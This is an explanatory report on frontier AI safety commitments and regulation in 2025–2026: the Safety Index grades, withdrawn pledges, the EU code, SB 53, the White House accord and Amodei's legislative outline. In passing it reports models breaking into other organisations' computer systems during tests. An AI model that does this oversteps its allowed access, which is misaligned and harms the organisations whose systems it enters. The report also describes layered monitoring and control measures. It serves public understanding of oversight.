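The Index is the broadest regular comparison of company practice. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its score as 2.66, on a scale where a B is worth 3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

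Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Reviewers complained that frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's own safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the wishes of senior executives. xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

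The grades warrant caution. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), several of the reviewers share its concerns. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give different evidence. Four companies did not answer the questionnaire, so a poor grade may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because customers can add the safeguards that suit them. The objection is fair for a bank using a model for customer service, but someone who wants to misuse the model can remove safeguards just as easily.

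Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. If so, the survey may be affecting disclosure more than safety.

### What outsiders cannot see

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence that a company had acted, so a company with a zero may have done nothing or may have acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting. Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights, because the description could help someone steal them.

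The opposite error is just as likely, because a published policy earns credit even if staff ignore it. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether staff follow it, and may learn the truth only from a leak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

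Public evidence is weakest on whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic were paying outsiders to attack their models before July 2023 and would probably have continued without a pledge. Researchers can hardly compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, because nearly all the leading American developers signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did for each commitment, and especially what it changed.

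### Weakened and withdrawn pledges

The clearest reversal was Google's on weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The list was stricter than the first British principle, which makes an exception for national security. Google deleted it on 4 February 2025. Its senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI, said that democracies should lead, and called for companies and governments with shared values to work together on national security.

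That argument supports selling AI to democratic armies, but it does not explain why Google also dropped its promise on surveillance. Google's new principles still refer to human rights and international law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although some of them kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

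Companies have revised their safety frameworks as well.

| Company and date | Change | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Must first confirm and publicly acknowledge that the risks have changed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its new security level to withstand sophisticated insiders | Narrowed the level to the attackers it considered in scope |
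| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind | A pause by careful developers would let the least careful set the pace |

The May 2025 change took effect about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the new security level, so the company met a standard it had just made easier. Protecting against a determined insider is difficult, and Anthropic may have been right that its original standard was unrealistic for that model. But the change gave outsiders even less reason to trust the next threshold.

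The argument against pausing alone is reasonable. If one company stops and three continue, dangerous models will still appear, and the company that stopped will have less influence over them. But competition was already intense when the companies made their promises in 2023 and 2024, and a pledge to stop matters only when a company would lose something by stopping. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model above a company's thresholds also has no exception for what rivals do, so the new conditions are hard to reconcile with it.

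In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice attracts recruits and customers until others copy it. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits this account, but competition can also spread weaker practices. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and its reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry.

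### Europe's code of practice

The EU turned similar promises into legal duties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale in August 2025 into compliance.

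The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires a framework with risk levels, tests and responses, much as the Seoul commitments did. It also names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

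Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies, whereas a company could ignore the White House commitments altogether.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take the model off the market. In December 2026 these powers were four months old, and it was too early to tell whether they had changed how companies build models.

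### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

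| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office under the code | Public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
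| Power to stop a model | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable. If a company publishes a rule that it will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date, California's attorney general can seek a fine, whereas in 2024 the company would have risked only embarrassment.

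California's SB 53 does more to expose broken promises than to prevent weak ones, because each company still writes its own safety framework. A company can remove a test from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the act took effect, and the act gave California no power to prevent this. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

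### A new White House pledge

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic alone reported four cases. The US government responded with another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September.

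Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control. Staff monitor the models, and a separate internal team checks their work. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls are effective, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone else. This improves on the 2023 commitments because it has someone at each level check the level below. But each company can choose its own auditor, and nobody outside can penalise a bad result. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

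The signatories disagreed with the administration about what should come next. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Sacks had already said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

### Amodei's outline and its critics

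On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a federal law, in the essay that describes the Race to the Top. It has five parts:

- **Risk assessment:** frontier developers must assess the dangers of their models.
- **Testing and audits:** outsiders must test the models and check the developer's claims.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent experts work inside the company with access like an employee's.
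- **A speed limit:** a developer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** the government can block training that is too risky.

The most unusual part is the speed limit, a delay that would give evaluators a fixed period to look for faults. If each model helps to build a better one within days, people may not have time to discover a fault before the next model inherits it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

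He also writes that the September accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. This somewhat overstates the similarity, because the accord calls for an outside auditor to assess controls but does not mention permanent access to the company.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can and already does some of what the law would require. But the plan would also restrict Anthropic, since few companies are better placed to use a strong model to build the next one.

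An earlier draft had drawn criticism from both Sacks and safety advocates. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks objected that it would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI, and so would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because computing power gets cheaper each year, which makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. California's revenue test is one solution. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and by then it might be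 too late to prevent it.

Other critics object to the companies' role in general. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but says Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. His objection is a good reason for legislators to take advice from elsewhere, though they will still need technical information that only the companies have.

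In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability works well when a victim can identify the product and the maker can afford to pay. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, neither might be true, and compensation would come after the deaths. Liability can also be combined with testing before release, as it is for medicines.

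Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for a federal AI law. But in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks the White House may resist.

### Did the voluntary texts prepare the laws or delay them?

The frontier AI safety commitments prepared the way for legislation in some places, and the best evidence of this is in California. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators observed that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The act then requires what the better companies were already doing. The findings cite the earlier practice, and the act's requirements closely match it. The match is distinctive because hardly anyone used such frameworks before 2023.

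The voluntary texts shaped the details of European regulation but did not start it. The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of large models in June 2023, a month before the White House announced its commitments. The code of practice came later and follows the pattern of thresholds, tests and responses that companies had developed. The AI Act required the code's drafters to take international approaches into account. Yoshua Bengio also carried ideas from the international work into the code. He led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the code's safety chapter.

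Voluntary promises also gave opponents of regulation an alternative. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU rely on codes of conduct for the largest models, initially without penalties. The proposal failed, but it put agreement on the AI Act at risk in the last weeks of negotiations. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the US government that companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership should be exempt from state AI laws. The accord of September 2026 served a similar purpose for the US administration. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

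It is harder to show that the commitments caused the delay in Congress. In 2023 the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also wrote that they had to lead to regulation. More than three years later Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. But it had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though there was no comparable pledge on privacy, and Trump opposed new rules for AI after he returned to office. The commitments made inaction easier to defend, but Congress would probably not have acted much sooner without them.
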